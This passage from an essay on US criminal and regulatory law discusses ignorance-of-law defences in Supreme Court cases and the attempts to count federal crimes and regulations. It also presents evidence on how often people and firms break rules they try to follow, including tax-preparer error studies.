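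*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) dealt with a mistake about the defendant's legal status. A foreign student lost his university place, and with it his right to stay in the United States. He then fired guns at a shooting range. Federal law bars foreigners who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was in the country unlawfully, but not that he knew about the ban. In *Greer v. United States* (2021), the Court said this requirement would rarely help people barred because of a felony conviction, since felons usually know they are felons.

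The Court was interpreting statutes in these four cases, so Congress could change the result, as it did after *Ratzlaf*, but it seldom does. Klein and Grobey list a dozen rulings that narrowed federal crimes and, in their notes, mark only two as superseded by later statutes.

*Lambert v. California* (1957) went further because it rested on the Constitution. A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to stay in the city for more than five days without registering with the police. Virginia Lambert, who had a forgery conviction, had lived there for over seven years when police arrested her on suspicion of another offense. The trial judge would not let her argue that she did not know about the duty to register. The Supreme Court reversed her conviction 5–4, holding that the city could not punish her unless she knew, or probably knew, of the duty and still failed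 to register.

Justice Felix Frankfurter predicted in dissent that *Lambert* would be an isolated ruling, "a derelict on the waters of the law", and he was mostly right. The Supreme Court itself remarked in 1982 that the limited use of *Lambert* lent some credence to his prediction (quoted in Low and Wood 2020). Klein and Grobey found no other case in which the Court held a strict liability conviction unconstitutional.

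### Vague, ambiguous and impossible duties

Courts can also refuse to apply a criminal law that is too vague. Under the US Constitution, a criminal statute must be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and must not leave the police free to enforce it however they like. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people wandering the streets to show the police "credible and reliable" identification. The law didn't explain what counted, so each officer could decide. More often, the Court keeps a vague statute and narrows it. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), it limited a broad ban on schemes to deprive people of "honest services" to schemes involving bribes or kickbacks.

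The rule of lenity is a weaker protection. If a criminal statute is still ambiguous after a court has tried every other way of interpreting it, the court should choose the reading that favours the defendant. The Supreme Court cited the rule in *Liparota* and in *Yates*, the grouper case. Judges disagree about how much ambiguity the rule requires, and many use it only to support a conclusion they have already reached.

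Neither doctrine addresses clear rules that nobody has heard of. Stevenson (2004), in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, observes that courts have never required the public to actually be aware of the law. The six-foot leash rule is clear, so a visitor who has never read it can't complain that it is vague.

An old legal maxim holds that the law does not compel the impossible. The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that many American states have adopted in whole or part, applies this by making people liable for failing to do something only if they were physically capable of doing it. For example, a driver who must report an accident commits no crime by failing to report it while unconscious.

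The maxim partly helps a company that faces conflicting orders from two countries. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), an American court had ordered a Swiss company to produce bank records that Swiss law forbade it to disclose. When the company failed to produce them all, the judge dismissed its lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that dismissal was too harsh, because the company had tried in good faith and could not comply. But the Court did not cancel the order, and it allowed the judge to hold the missing records against the company at trial.

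Courts are much less sympathetic to people who could have avoided the duty altogether. A café owner who can't afford a legally required fire exit may be unable to comply while she stays open, but she can close.

### Dangerous goods and responsible officers

The excuses are narrowest for people who deal in things that can hurt the public. In *International Minerals* (1971), a company had shipped sulphuric acid and another dangerous acid without the required description on the shipping papers. It was a crime to "knowingly" violate the shipping regulations, and the company said it had not known about them. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that regulation of dangerous acids is so likely that anyone who knows he is handling them must be presumed to know of the rules. A shipper who honestly thought he was sending distilled water would still have a defence.

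Fourteen years later, the Court read "knowingly" in the food stamp law to require knowledge that the conduct was unauthorised. The grammar of the two statutes explains only part of the difference between the rulings. A reasonable person would expect rules about shipping acid, but might use food stamps in an unauthorised way without suspecting that a rule forbade it.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court did not even require the defendant to know the facts. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below standard, and nobody proved that he knew. The Court voted five to four to uphold his misdemeanour conviction. It admitted that this might be hard on him, but preferred to put the burden on people with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on customers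 who can't protect themselves.

Klein and Grobey say that the federal food and drug law is the only federal statute they know of that allows conviction without any knowledge of the facts. Biggs, by contrast, repeated in Congress the claim that half of the laws on nonviolent, non-drug offences have no mens rea requirement. The figures differ partly because Klein and Grobey go by how courts read the statutes, and put offences where the defendant knows the facts but not the law in a separate category. Even so, one statute seems too few, since the lost snowmobiler whom Sullum mentions apparently did not know that he was in a protected wilderness.

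### Where the excuse stops: Lambert and Park

John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970, federal inspectors wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. They found rats in its Baltimore warehouse the next year and wrote to him again. When they went back to Baltimore in March 1972, conditions were better but there were still signs of rodents. Park said he had asked his staff to deal with the problem and didn't see what more he could usefully have done. A jury convicted him, and in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three.

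Lambert's and Park's cases look alike in some ways. Both defendants were prosecuted for something they had failed to do, and neither jury had to find a guilty mind. The trial courts fined each of them $250, although Lambert also got three years' probation.

If the only test were the usual rule that a mistake of fact is a better excuse than ignorance of the law, Lambert should have lost, because she knew she was a felon living in Los Angeles and was ignorant only of the ordinance. Park, who relied on others to clean a warehouse in another city, would have had the better excuse.

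The more important question was whether anything should have prompted Lambert and Park to ask what the law required. Living in a city does not normally make people wonder whether they have to register with the police, and the Court stressed that Lambert's conduct was "wholly passive". But anyone who stores food for sale should expect rules about rats, and Park had also received two letters.

Lambert and Park also differed in their power to comply. Lambert could easily have registered if someone had told her to, but the police charged her without giving her the chance. Park had months to act and the authority to do so for the whole company. The Court said that food law demands "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" from people in his position, but not what is "objectively impossible". An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation could raise that as a defence, but delegating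 the work did not make Park powerless.

So the excuse seems to stop applying once someone takes on an activity that a sensible person would expect the law to regulate. A company that used AI agents to sell food or ship chemicals probably couldn't rely on it, as in Park, since the company would have chosen the activity and could supervise the agents or stop using them.

The magician's case falls between *Lambert* and *Park*. Unlike Lambert, he was running a business, but pulling a rabbit out of a hat doesn't suggest federal regulation the way a warehouse full of food does. *Lambert* is too narrow for him to rely on, and *Park* involved a man inspectors had already warned.

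### Who can use these defences

A defence is not much use to someone who can't risk a trial. Guilty pleas produced 97.4% of federal convictions in 2010, according to Klein and Grobey. Karakatsanis (2019), in *Punishment Bureaucracy*, cites estimates that 90% of federal defendants cannot afford their own lawyer and that about 80% of state defendants qualify for one at public expense. Critics can argue that the defences in *Liparota* and *Cheek* mainly help people with the money and nerve to go to trial.

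But the rulings also help many people who never go to trial. If prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew the law, they must consider whether they can prove it before they bring the charge, and they decide not to charge some people at all. If they do bring the charge, the defendant's lawyer can use any doubt about that proof to get a better deal. Klein and Grobey attribute the high rate of guilty pleas partly to federal prosecutors choosing only very strong cases, and they believe that few if any unwitting people are in federal prison because of unfair prosecutions.

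But a defendant who really didn't know the law may still plead guilty rather than risk a long sentence if a jury doesn't believe her. Klein and Grobey themselves name unequal bargaining power, harsh mandatory sentences and poor access to the prosecution's evidence among the most pressing problems in the federal system. They think the worst injustices happen in state courts, where many defendants have inadequate lawyers. Someone like Councilman also can't get back the years and money spent waiting for an acquittal.

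The reply is weakest for minor offences. The Constitution does not guarantee a free lawyer to a defendant whose sentence includes no jail time, and it usually does not guarantee a jury when the maximum sentence is six months or less. A tourist with an eight-foot leash might have to argue her case to a judge without a lawyer. None of the doctrines above would clearly help her, so she would probably do better to pay the fine.

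Some writers want a broader defence. The Heritage Foundation's *The Need for a Mistake of Law Defense* argues that regulatory crimes demand too much of ordinary people, who often lack the technical knowledge to understand them. *Normative Ignorance* (2022) would excuse anyone who had no reasonable opportunity to learn the law, or who reasonably inferred from widely accepted norms that her conduct was lawful. That would help people who guess the law from their morals, as the participants in the 2001 study did. The tourist could try this defence too, but she might have to spend a day in court to avoid the fine.

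## How much law there is and how much applies to one actor

Both sides of the argument about compliance cite the number of rules. Researchers have tried several times to count American laws, especially federal crimes. They have done much less to find out how many of those laws apply to any one person, which matters more for compliance.

### Counting federal crimes

Federal courts can't create crimes, so every federal crime comes from a statute, but the crimes are still hard to count. One reason is that Congress has never put them all in one place. Many are in Title 18 of the US Code, the official collection of general federal statutes, but others are scattered through the rest of the Code, where they can be hard to tell from civil penalties.

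Another problem is that a single provision can contain one crime or several, depending on how you read it. For example, the law that prosecutors used against the fisherman John Yates could contain one crime or seven, because it covers anyone who alters, destroys, mutilates, conceals, covers up or falsifies a record or object, or makes a false entry in a record.

The Department of Justice made the first serious attempt to count federal crimes in the early 1980s, while it was trying to get Congress to pass a comprehensive criminal code. Its staff went through all 23,000 pages of the US Code by hand and counted about 3,000 crimes. When a provision listed several traditional crimes, such as theft and fraud, they counted each one, but when it listed several other acts, they counted them together as one crime.

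Accounts differ on whether officials finished reviewing the Code. A 2017 memo by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says they gave up after two years. *Revisiting the Explosive Growth of Federal Crimes* (Baker, 2008) describes a complete review with an approximate result. Baker, a law professor, had interviewed the official who ran the project, so his account is probably more reliable.

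In 1998 the American Bar Association decided that it could not afford to repeat the exercise, so it searched a legal database for variations on "fine" and "imprison" and found 1,020 sections and subsections that created crimes. This total is lower than the department's because it counts provisions, and one provision may contain several crimes.

Baker built on both efforts. He estimated there were 4,000 federal crimes at the start of 2000, then looked for new ones in the laws Congress passed from 2000 through 2007. He found 452, for a total of at least 4,450. He also checked amendments, because Congress can create a crime by adding a paragraph to an existing section without using either of the bar association's search words. The 452 are well documented, but the estimate of 4,000 makes up the other 90% of his total.

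Baker also recorded whether each new provision mentioned a state of mind. Of the 237 provisions that created crimes in those eight years, 55 (about 23%) did not. That is well below the half that Biggs cited to Congress, although Biggs was talking about nonviolent, non-drug offences, whenever they were enacted.

### The "Count the Code" algorithm

*Count the Code* (2022), a joint study by the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, used an algorithm to search the US Code for language that creates crimes. Single words were poor search terms. The researchers read a random 100 sections containing some form of the word "fine", and only 28 of them created a crime. The others included sections on civil fines and one on works of fine art. For "violate", the number was 7.

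They did much better with longer phrases that legislators use to set punishments, such as "imprisoned not more than" and "shall be guilty of", and settled on twelve. In a random sample of 100 sections with at least one of these phrases, 98 created a crime. In another sample of 100 with none of them, no section did.

The algorithm found 1,510 sections that create at least one crime, about 3% of the Code's 48,367 sections. To estimate the number of crimes, the researchers sampled these sections and counted the crimes in each by Baker's rules. Sections in Title 18 averaged about three crimes each and sections elsewhere about four, which gave an estimated total of 5,199.

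| Count | Period covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | To early 1983 | Reading every page | About 3,000 crimes |
| American Bar Association | To the end of 1996 | Searching for "fine" and "imprison" | 1,020 sections and subsections |
| Baker | To the end of 2007 | Adding new crimes to an earlier estimate | At least 4,450 crimes |
| Heritage and Mercatus | To 2018–19 | Searching for twelve phrases, then sampling | 1,510 sections, about 5,199 crimes |

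The researchers warn that their algorithm cannot count individual crimes precisely and may have missed some provisions. An earlier test with ten phrases had also found no missed crimes. But nearly 47,000 sections contain none of the phrases. If 1% of them created crimes, the true total would be about 470 sections higher, and two samples of 100 would both contain none of those sections about 13% of the time.

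The number of sections that create crimes rose by 36% between 1994 and 2019, from 1,111 to 1,510. Over half of that increase came in the first two years. From 1996 the number grew by only about 0.5% a year, which is hard to reconcile with Baker's view that Congress had kept up the pace of the 1980s. The difference may be partly because Baker counted new crimes and does not seem to have subtracted repealed ones.

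In their summary of the study, McLaughlin and Palagashvili also give an estimate of 3,825 crimes for 1994. Both this estimate and the 2019 one come to 3.44 crimes per section. The researchers seem to have applied the same averages to both years, so the growth in estimated crimes adds no evidence beyond the growth in sections.

The oldest edition the algorithm could read was from 1994, so its counts can't show whether the number of federal crimes grew faster in earlier decades. The bar association's report suggests it did. The report found that over 40% of the federal criminal provisions enacted since the Civil War dated from 1970 or later.

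A larger number of crimes does not necessarily mean that more conduct is criminal. In 1994, for example, Congress made it a federal crime to steal major artworks from museums, although such theft was already illegal in every state. The federal law against wire fraud, by contrast, is a single section that covers almost any scheme to cheat someone by phone or email.

### Where the 300,000 figure comes from

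None of these counts includes crimes that consist of breaking a regulation. Critics of federal law usually put the number of those at 300,000. The libertarian Cato Institute stated as fact that there are "over 300,000 federal regulatory crimes" when it welcomed President Trump's executive order in May 2025.

Baker's footnotes lead back to a 1991 article by the law professor John Coffee in the *Boston University Law Review* about the difference between crimes and civil wrongs. Baker quotes a sentence from it that refers to over 300,000 federal regulations that "may be enforced criminally". Baker calls the figure an estimate and does not explain how anyone reached it.

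People repeated the figure with growing confidence. Lavine (2010), testifying to Congress for a group of defence lawyers, gave a range from at least 10,000 to "quite possibly as many as 300,000". A speaker at a hearing of the House Judiciary Committee (2013) dropped the lower number and calculated that regulatory crimes outnumber statutory ones by 67 to 1. By 2014, the Heritage Foundation's *Criminal Law and the Administrative State* called 300,000 a conservative estimate and said that agencies added dozens or hundreds more every year. If so, the total should have risen a good deal since 1991, but the figure has stayed the same, which suggests nobody had counted again.

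The figure of 10,000, which comes from the bar association's 1998 report, is no more reliable. Baker took it to mean 10,000 additional crimes, while Heritage's 2017 memo describes it as the number of regulations that carry criminal or civil penalties.

Regulatory crimes are harder to count than statutory ones because the rule and the punishment are usually in different places. GianCarlo Canaparo, one of the researchers behind *Count the Code*, told the Senate that identifying a regulatory crime requires at least two provisions. His example, which Reason reported, was a regulation that sets out what Swiss cheese must be like, while a separate provision can make selling the wrong cheese a crime.

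The total depends heavily on what counts as one crime. Some statutes make it a crime to knowingly break any regulation issued under them, as in the case of the company that shipped acid. There could easily be hundreds of thousands of crimes if each requirement in those regulations counts separately, but far fewer if each penalty clause counts as one crime, however many regulations it covers. The figure of 300,000 might be about right under the first definition, but it is an old estimate with no known method behind it, so it isn't reliable enough to cite as a count.

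### What agencies have listed since 2025

The executive order was partly meant to replace this guesswork. It gave each agency 365 days to list every regulation that the agency or the Department of Justice can enforce with criminal penalties, along with the range of penalties and the required state of mind for each offence (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies must post their lists online and update them at least once a year. The order exempts immigration, national security and defence.

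Several agencies published lists around the deadline of 9 May 2026. The Department of Justice listed 62 offences and explained that it mostly enforces statutes and writes few regulations. According to Orrick's *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found dozens. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, found one, the unauthorised use or disclosure of its confidential information. Its regulation forbids this, but a separate statute sets the penalty of up to ten years in prison.

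The Environmental Protection Agency has a much larger body of rules. Liskow & Lewis' *EPA Releases Report On Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) describes the agency's list of offences under at least eleven statutes. The Department of Education and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also published reports.

These lists do not yet replace the 300,000 figure. Nobody appears to have added them up, and a total would be hard to interpret because it would leave out the exempt areas and agencies may differ in what they count as one offence. The Department of Justice also told its staff to prioritise offences it had enforced, had threatened to enforce or meant to enforce, so its list will tend to leave out the forgotten rules that critics worry about most.

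But someone who wants to avoid prosecution may find a list of this kind more useful than a complete one. Unlisted regulations are still binding, but under the order prosecuting an unlisted offence is "strongly discouraged", and the order directs the Attorney General to consider whether an offence is listed before starting a case.

### The size of the regulations

The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the permanent rules of federal agencies, fills 236 volumes and more than 175,000 pages. The executive order also says that it has over 48,000 sections. This is probably a mistake, since *Count the Code* gives almost exactly that number for the US Code, which is much shorter.

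Page counts depend on layout, and many pages contain definitions or background. McLaughlin (2026) describes an alternative he created, RegData, which counts "restrictions", words and phrases that usually signal a duty or a ban: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". In the late 2010s, the federal total was a little over a million restrictions in roughly 100 million words. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute, forty hours a week, would take more than three years.

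The number of restrictions differs from the number of duties a person or company has. Some restrictions bind the agency itself, such as a rule that an official must answer an application within 60 days, and a single "must" can introduce a list of twenty requirements. The count is therefore better for comparing years or industries than for estimating how many duties anyone has.

Another measure is the number of new rules issued each year. Federal agencies issued 2,441 rules in 2025, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026). The House Budget Committee (2025) gives 3,248 for 2024, which would make this a drop of about a quarter. But issuing fewer new rules does not in itself shrink the body of law, and some new rules repeal old ones.

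Agencies also tell people what to do in manuals, memos and published answers to common questions, which McLaughlin calls regulatory "dark matter" because the Code does not contain them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* examined 646 actions that the Trump administration had counted as deregulation and found that 428 concerned guidance, policy letters and internal documents and did not revise the Code. Such guidance usually does not bind the public by itself, but a business that ignores it takes a risk, because the guidance explains how the agency interprets binding rules.

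### Growth in Germany and Britain

Law is growing outside the United States too. Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex societies and the growth of the law*, compared American and German federal statutes from 1994 to 2018. In both countries the statutes became longer and referred to one another more often. The researchers used these cross-references to sort the statutes into topics, and concluded that the growth came mainly from the expansion of the welfare state, supported by an expansion of taxation.

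This suggests that much of the growth in law does not add to what an ordinary person must do. A law on disability benefits may run to hundreds of pages, most of them addressed to the officials who pay the benefits or the people who claim them. Tax law, by contrast, applies to almost everyone who earns money.

In Britain, James Chalmers and Fiona Leverick counted the offences that the Blair and Cameron governments created in their first years in office. Most were created by ministers' regulations rather than Acts of Parliament. Most also applied to people in particular roles, such as those running a certain kind of business, rather than to the general public. In later work, they found that British governments were already creating offences in large numbers in the 1950s.

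### One web designer in Philadelphia

RegData can estimate how much of the federal regulatory code concerns a particular industry. This helps show what applies to one business, but it omits statutes, court decisions, and state and city law. To see how much those matter, suppose a woman designs websites from her home in Philadelphia. She has no employees, earns $60,000 a year and works for local shops and restaurants.

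Many rules don't apply to her. She employs nobody, so she has no duties about wages, overtime or workplace safety. Unlike a hairdresser, she doesn't need a professional licence. The table shows most of the rules that do apply.

| Area of law | What it requires of her | Can she count it? |
|---|---|---|
| City licence and taxes | A business licence and two annual tax returns | Yes |
| State registration and taxes | An annual return, and registration of any trade name | Mostly |
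| Federal income tax | An annual return and quarterly payments | The filings, but not the rules on what she can deduct |
| Marketing | A postal address and a way to opt out in promotional emails; no deceptive claims | The email rules, but not the ways to deceive |
| Copyright | Permission for the images, fonts and code she copies, with some exceptions | No |
| Privacy and wiretapping | Care over how her sites track visitors | No |
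| Discrimination | Not refusing customers on grounds such as race or sexual orientation | One duty, with unclear limits |
| Contract and negligence | Delivering what she promised, with reasonable skill | No |

The taxes and licences are the easiest part to count. Each year she files one federal, one state and two city returns, and makes quarterly payments to both the federal and state governments. That makes twelve deadlines, plus any advance payments the city requires, and an accountant could put them all in a calendar.

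Even so, she could miss something. Philadelphia used to exempt the first $100,000 of a firm's receipts from its business income and receipts tax, so she owed nothing. The city ended that exemption starting with the 2025 tax year, so someone who had correctly ignored the tax for years would now break the law by continuing to ignore it. She might also not know that Pennsylvania requires people who trade under an invented name to register it and advertise it in newspapers.

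The basic rule of copyright, by contrast, takes one sentence to state, but she has to apply it constantly. If she builds twenty sites a year and each uses fifty images, fonts and pieces of code by other people, she has a thousand chances to infringe. She is liable even if a client gave her a photograph and wrongly assured her that he owned it. If each use and each tax deadline carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, she has about a 37% chance of going a year without infringing, but a nearly 99% chance of meeting all twelve tax deadlines.

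She can't count her privacy duties either, because it isn't clear what they are. Many shops want software that records what visitors click on. Pennsylvania's wiretap law generally requires the consent of everyone involved in a communication. In *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit under that law against an online shop and a marketing firm whose code tracked a customer's browsing. It is less clear whether a designer who only installs such code could also be liable.

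The limits of discrimination law are uncertain for her trade in particular. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a Colorado web designer who did not want to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. It held that the state could not force her to create messages she disagreed with. The ruling probably doesn't allow a designer in Philadelphia to refuse a gay restaurant owner who wants an ordinary site with a menu. Courts have not said where the line is for the many jobs in between.

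Some law binds only a web designer's clients. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires restaurants to serve disabled customers, and whether that covers their websites depends partly on the court. The duty is the restaurant's, but the designer takes on part of it if her contract promises a site that complies with the law. She also has to follow any terms she accepts from a hosting company, a payment processor or a font supplier.

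How much law applies to her depends on what is counted. Only a tiny part of the million restrictions in the federal code applies to her, and she could list her regular filings on one page. But a list of every act that might put her in breach would be endless, and most of the items would come from a few broad rules about copying, honesty and care.

The law that applies to her also changes with what she does. If she hires an assistant, she becomes subject to payroll taxes and employment law. If a client starts selling to customers in Germany, European data protection law may apply to the site. An AI agent doing the same work for designers in fifty cities would need to know each city's taxes and licences, and which ones applied to each designer.

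## How often people and firms break rules they try to follow

The web designer's one-in-a-thousand error rate was an assumption. Real rates of lawbreaking are often much higher, but they include people who were not trying to comply. To judge whether the amount of law is to blame, we need to know why people broke the law. Some don't know the rule exists, some know it but misunderstand it, some can't afford to comply, and some choose not to. More rules could make any of the first three problems more common, but they do little to explain why a driver who sees the speed limit ignores it.

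### Offences people admit to

*Our law-abiding law-breakers* (Wallerstein and Wyle, 1947) reports a postal survey that asked 1,698 adults in New York which of 49 offences they had committed. Ninety-nine percent admitted at least one, and even ministers of religion admitted an average of eight. Nearly two-thirds of the men admitted a felony.

The survey is good evidence that lawbreaking is common, although its sample wasn't random. It doesn't show that people break the law without knowing it. Respondents could report only offences they had noticed and remembered, and the list included offences such as theft and tax evasion, which people know are illegal. The survey also covered people's whole adult lives, so the 99% would include someone who stole a hotel towel at twenty and never broke another law. The figure therefore doesn't show that people commit anything close to three felonies a day.

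### Speeding

Speeding is easier to measure because the data doesn't depend on people admitting to it. Britain's Department for Transport uses automatic counters to record car speeds in free-flowing traffic. In 2023, more than 40% of cars broke the limit on motorways, and a similar share did on roads with a 30 mph limit. On single-carriageway roads with the national limit of 60 mph, only about 10% did.

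Drivers don't know the law any better on country roads than on other roads, but country roads are often narrow and winding, so 60 mph feels fast enough. The speed limit is a very simple rule, and drivers have to learn it for their test. Most speeding is therefore probably a choice by people who expect to get away with it.

Some violations come from inattention. A driver who lets her speed creep up on a long hill knows and understands the speed limit and means to obey it. People would make slips like this even if the speed limit were the only law.

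### Tehranian's 83 infringements

The law professor John Tehranian (2007) tried to show in *Infringement Nation* that people constantly break copyright law without noticing. He followed an invented law professor, also called John, through an ordinary day. The blog post *The problems with copyright* quotes the tally of 83 infringements: 50 notes and drawings, 20 emails, five photographs, three legal articles, and one each of a poem, a painting, a musical composition, a cartoon character and an architect's drawing. At $150,000 each, the fictional John would owe $12.45 million for the day and about $4.5 billion for the year.

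The arithmetic is right, but $150,000 is the most a US court can award per work for wilful infringement. According to the abstract of *Infringement Nation*, John incurs his liability "unwittingly", so the total would be much lower if the court believed him.

| Award per work | When it applies | Total for 83 works |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $12,450,000 |
| $30,000 | Maximum otherwise | $2,490,000 |
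| $750 | Usual minimum | $62,250 |
| $200 | Minimum if he had no reason to think he was infringing | $16,600 |

Even the bottom row is probably too high. Mises Wire's *We are all copyright criminals* explains that the twenty emails, $3 million of the total, count as infringements because John's email program copies the message he is answering into his reply. But American law generally allows these fixed awards only if the owner registered the copyright before the infringement began, and hardly anyone registers an email. The people who wrote to John could usually claim only their actual losses, which would be nothing.

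The size of the award matters less for compliance than whether John infringed at all. Fair use allows some copying without permission. A court considers the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the person copied, and the effect on its market. John handed out the three articles in class, and the statute lists multiple copies for classroom use as an example of a purpose that may be fair. A separate exemption for teaching probably covers his reading the poem aloud to students. People who send an email normally expect the reply to quote it.

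The musical composition was "Happy Birthday", which John sang in a restaurant. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the company collecting royalties on the song had never owned a valid copyright in its lyrics. Without the song, the emails, the articles and the poem, 58 infringements remain, 50 of which are the notes and drawings.

Courts decide fair use case by case, so John can't be sure of any of this in advance. Tehranian could reasonably complain that the law is vague, but that doesn't justify treating every doubtful case as a violation. He also generalises from John's case to a larger claim. The Digital Media Law Project's *A Nation of Infringers* quotes him as saying that even the most law-abiding American does "thousands of actions that likely constitute copyright infringement" on any given day.

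The example is also a poor illustration of having too many laws, because all 83 acts fall under the same basic rule against copying without permission. If John is a serial infringer, it is because that rule is very broad, so repealing other laws would not help him.

### Errors on tax returns

Tax provides much better data, because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a sample of returns to measure how many contain errors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, analysed the results for 2006 to 2009 in *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014) and estimated that 55% of individual returns had an error that changed the tax due or the refund.

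The latest compliance rate looks much better because it measures the share of tax paid rather than the share of returns with errors. The IRS (2024) projects that people and businesses paid about 85% of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. A return that is wrong by ten dollars counts as an error but barely affects the total. In GAO's analysis, the median amount of extra tax owed was $263.

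The unpaid 15% came to $696 billion. About $94 billion of that was tax people reported on time but did not pay on time. Ignorance doesn't explain this part, because they had worked out what they owed and either lacked the money or chose not to pay on time. Another $63 billion came from people who did not file on time. The remaining $539 billion was tax people understated on their returns, and the causes of that are harder to separate.

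People report some kinds of income much more accurately than others. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* says that they report wages with 99% accuracy, but that the net misreporting rate is about 55% for income that the IRS hears little or nothing about from anyone else, such as some farm and rental income. A plumber knows that his cash earnings are taxable just as a nurse knows that her wages are, which suggests that much of the difference is due to temptation.

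But the plumber's income is also harder to report correctly. The nurse's employer sends her a form with the right number on it, while he has to keep his own records and decide which expenses he can deduct. So the difference between 1% and 55% probably overstates how much misreporting is deliberate.

GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) tries to estimate the deliberate part directly, and puts the annual loss from fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion. Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* reports that this is roughly 2% to 6% of tax owed. If all of it fell within the unpaid 15%, fraud would account for between an eighth and two-fifths of the shortfall. The head of the IRS thinks the estimate is too high because GAO's definition of fraud includes cases that could have a more innocent explanation.

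The Cato Institute's *New IRS tax gap estimate* attributes many tax gaps to misunderstanding, but some also come from people who couldn't pay or were careless.

Tax compliance doesn't seem to have fallen over time, although we might expect a fall if the growing volume of rules were making people break tax law. IRS's *The tax gap* describes compliance as relatively high and stable in estimates going back decades, and the Cato Institute says the rate is slightly higher than it was twenty years ago. But better software and more reporting by employers and banks could have hidden the effect of extra rules. The 85% rate for 2022 is also very weak evidence about recent years, because the IRS projected it largely from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016 and so came close to assuming a steady rate. Johnson reports that the agency has delayed its next update.

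### Paying someone to get it right

In fiscal 2024, 57% of individual taxpayers used a paid preparer, according to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026). If people can comply with complicated law by hiring help, these returns should be more accurate than the ones people prepare themselves.

In audits from 2006 to 2009, GAO found errors on 60% of tax returns from paid preparers and 50% of other returns. This is not a fair comparison, since people with complicated taxes are more likely to hire a preparer, and the preparer may be working from bad information supplied by the client.

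GAO's undercover visits avoid both problems because investigators gave preparers the facts and already knew the right answer. In early 2014, they went to 19 randomly chosen offices of tax-preparation chains in one American metropolitan area. Some posed as a waitress with cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her. Others posed as a mechanic whose family had income from side jobs.

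Only two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund. Four more were within $52, but the other 13 gave the client at least $100 too much. The largest errors came to $3,718, on a return where the correct refund was $3,804. GAO warns that the sample is too small to generalise from. In an earlier set of visits, two of 19 refunds were also correct, but even those returns contained other mistakes, according to Associated Press' *Audit Finds Problems in Most Tax Returns Done by Chain Preparers* (2006).

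The 2014 visits are particularly useful because GAO recorded what the preparers said. Twelve of them left out cash tips or other side income, which caused every error of more than $100. Two showed the mechanic what his refund would be with and without the side income before leaving it out, so they knew it mattered. Another told the waitress that she didn't have to report tips missing from her employer's form. He may have believed this, though a tax preparer would be expected to know the rule.

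Other errors look like honest misunderstandings. Three of the ten preparers who saw the waitress claimed a tax credit for the child who didn't live with her. One of them had asked how often the child stayed, consulted the office manager, and concluded that the waitress could claim the child if nobody else did. Five preparers deducted less sales tax than the mechanic was entitled to, an error that hurt their own client. All 19 preparers correctly left out a credit for childcare costs, but many did so for the wrong reason. They thought the problem was a missing Social Security number, when the mechanic couldn't have claimed the credit even with one.

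The rules on which child counts for which credit are hard. GAO calls the eligibility rules for refundable credits complex, and reports an IRS estimate that $26 billion of the $115 billion it paid out in fiscal 2021 was improper. Even IRS staff can get credits wrong. On four of 91 surprise visits to IRS walk-in centres, staff gave Treasury inspectors the wrong answer to a question about claiming a credit for college tuition, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*.

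A newer undercover test had similar results. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit, sent testers to preparers without professional credentials in six states during the 2025 filing season. Leddy's *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers* reports that they made 53 visits and obtained 25 returns. Nine of the 11 returns for unmarried parents were wrong, as were all eight for a self-employed person with cash income. Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers* adds that every return in the remaining scenario was wrong, so at most two of the 25 were right.

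That probably exaggerates how bad these preparers are. Many of the other visits produced no return because the preparer refused to continue without a child's Social Security card, so the count leaves out some of the more careful preparers. The causes were again mixed. Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* describes both confusion about home-office expenses and deductions that preparers had made up.

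These results count against the claim that people can comply by paying for advice, but most states let anyone prepare tax returns for money, and neither test covered accountants or law firms. Training may help. Oregon makes preparers study and pass a test, and GAO found that the odds of an accurate return from a paid preparer were 72% higher there than for a comparable return in the rest of the country. If half of the returns elsewhere were accurate, about 63% of comparable Oregon returns would be. The federal tax code is the same in every state, so the number of federal rules can't explain the difference. But California also required preparers to take courses, and its returns were less accurate than the rest of the country's.

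### Firms and environmental law

The survey of corporate lawyers that Ruhl and Salzman cite, published in the *National Law Journal* in 1993, covered companies' own violations as well as whether full compliance with environmental law was possible. About two-thirds of the more than 200 lawyers surveyed said that their company had broken federal or state environmental law at some point in the previous year.

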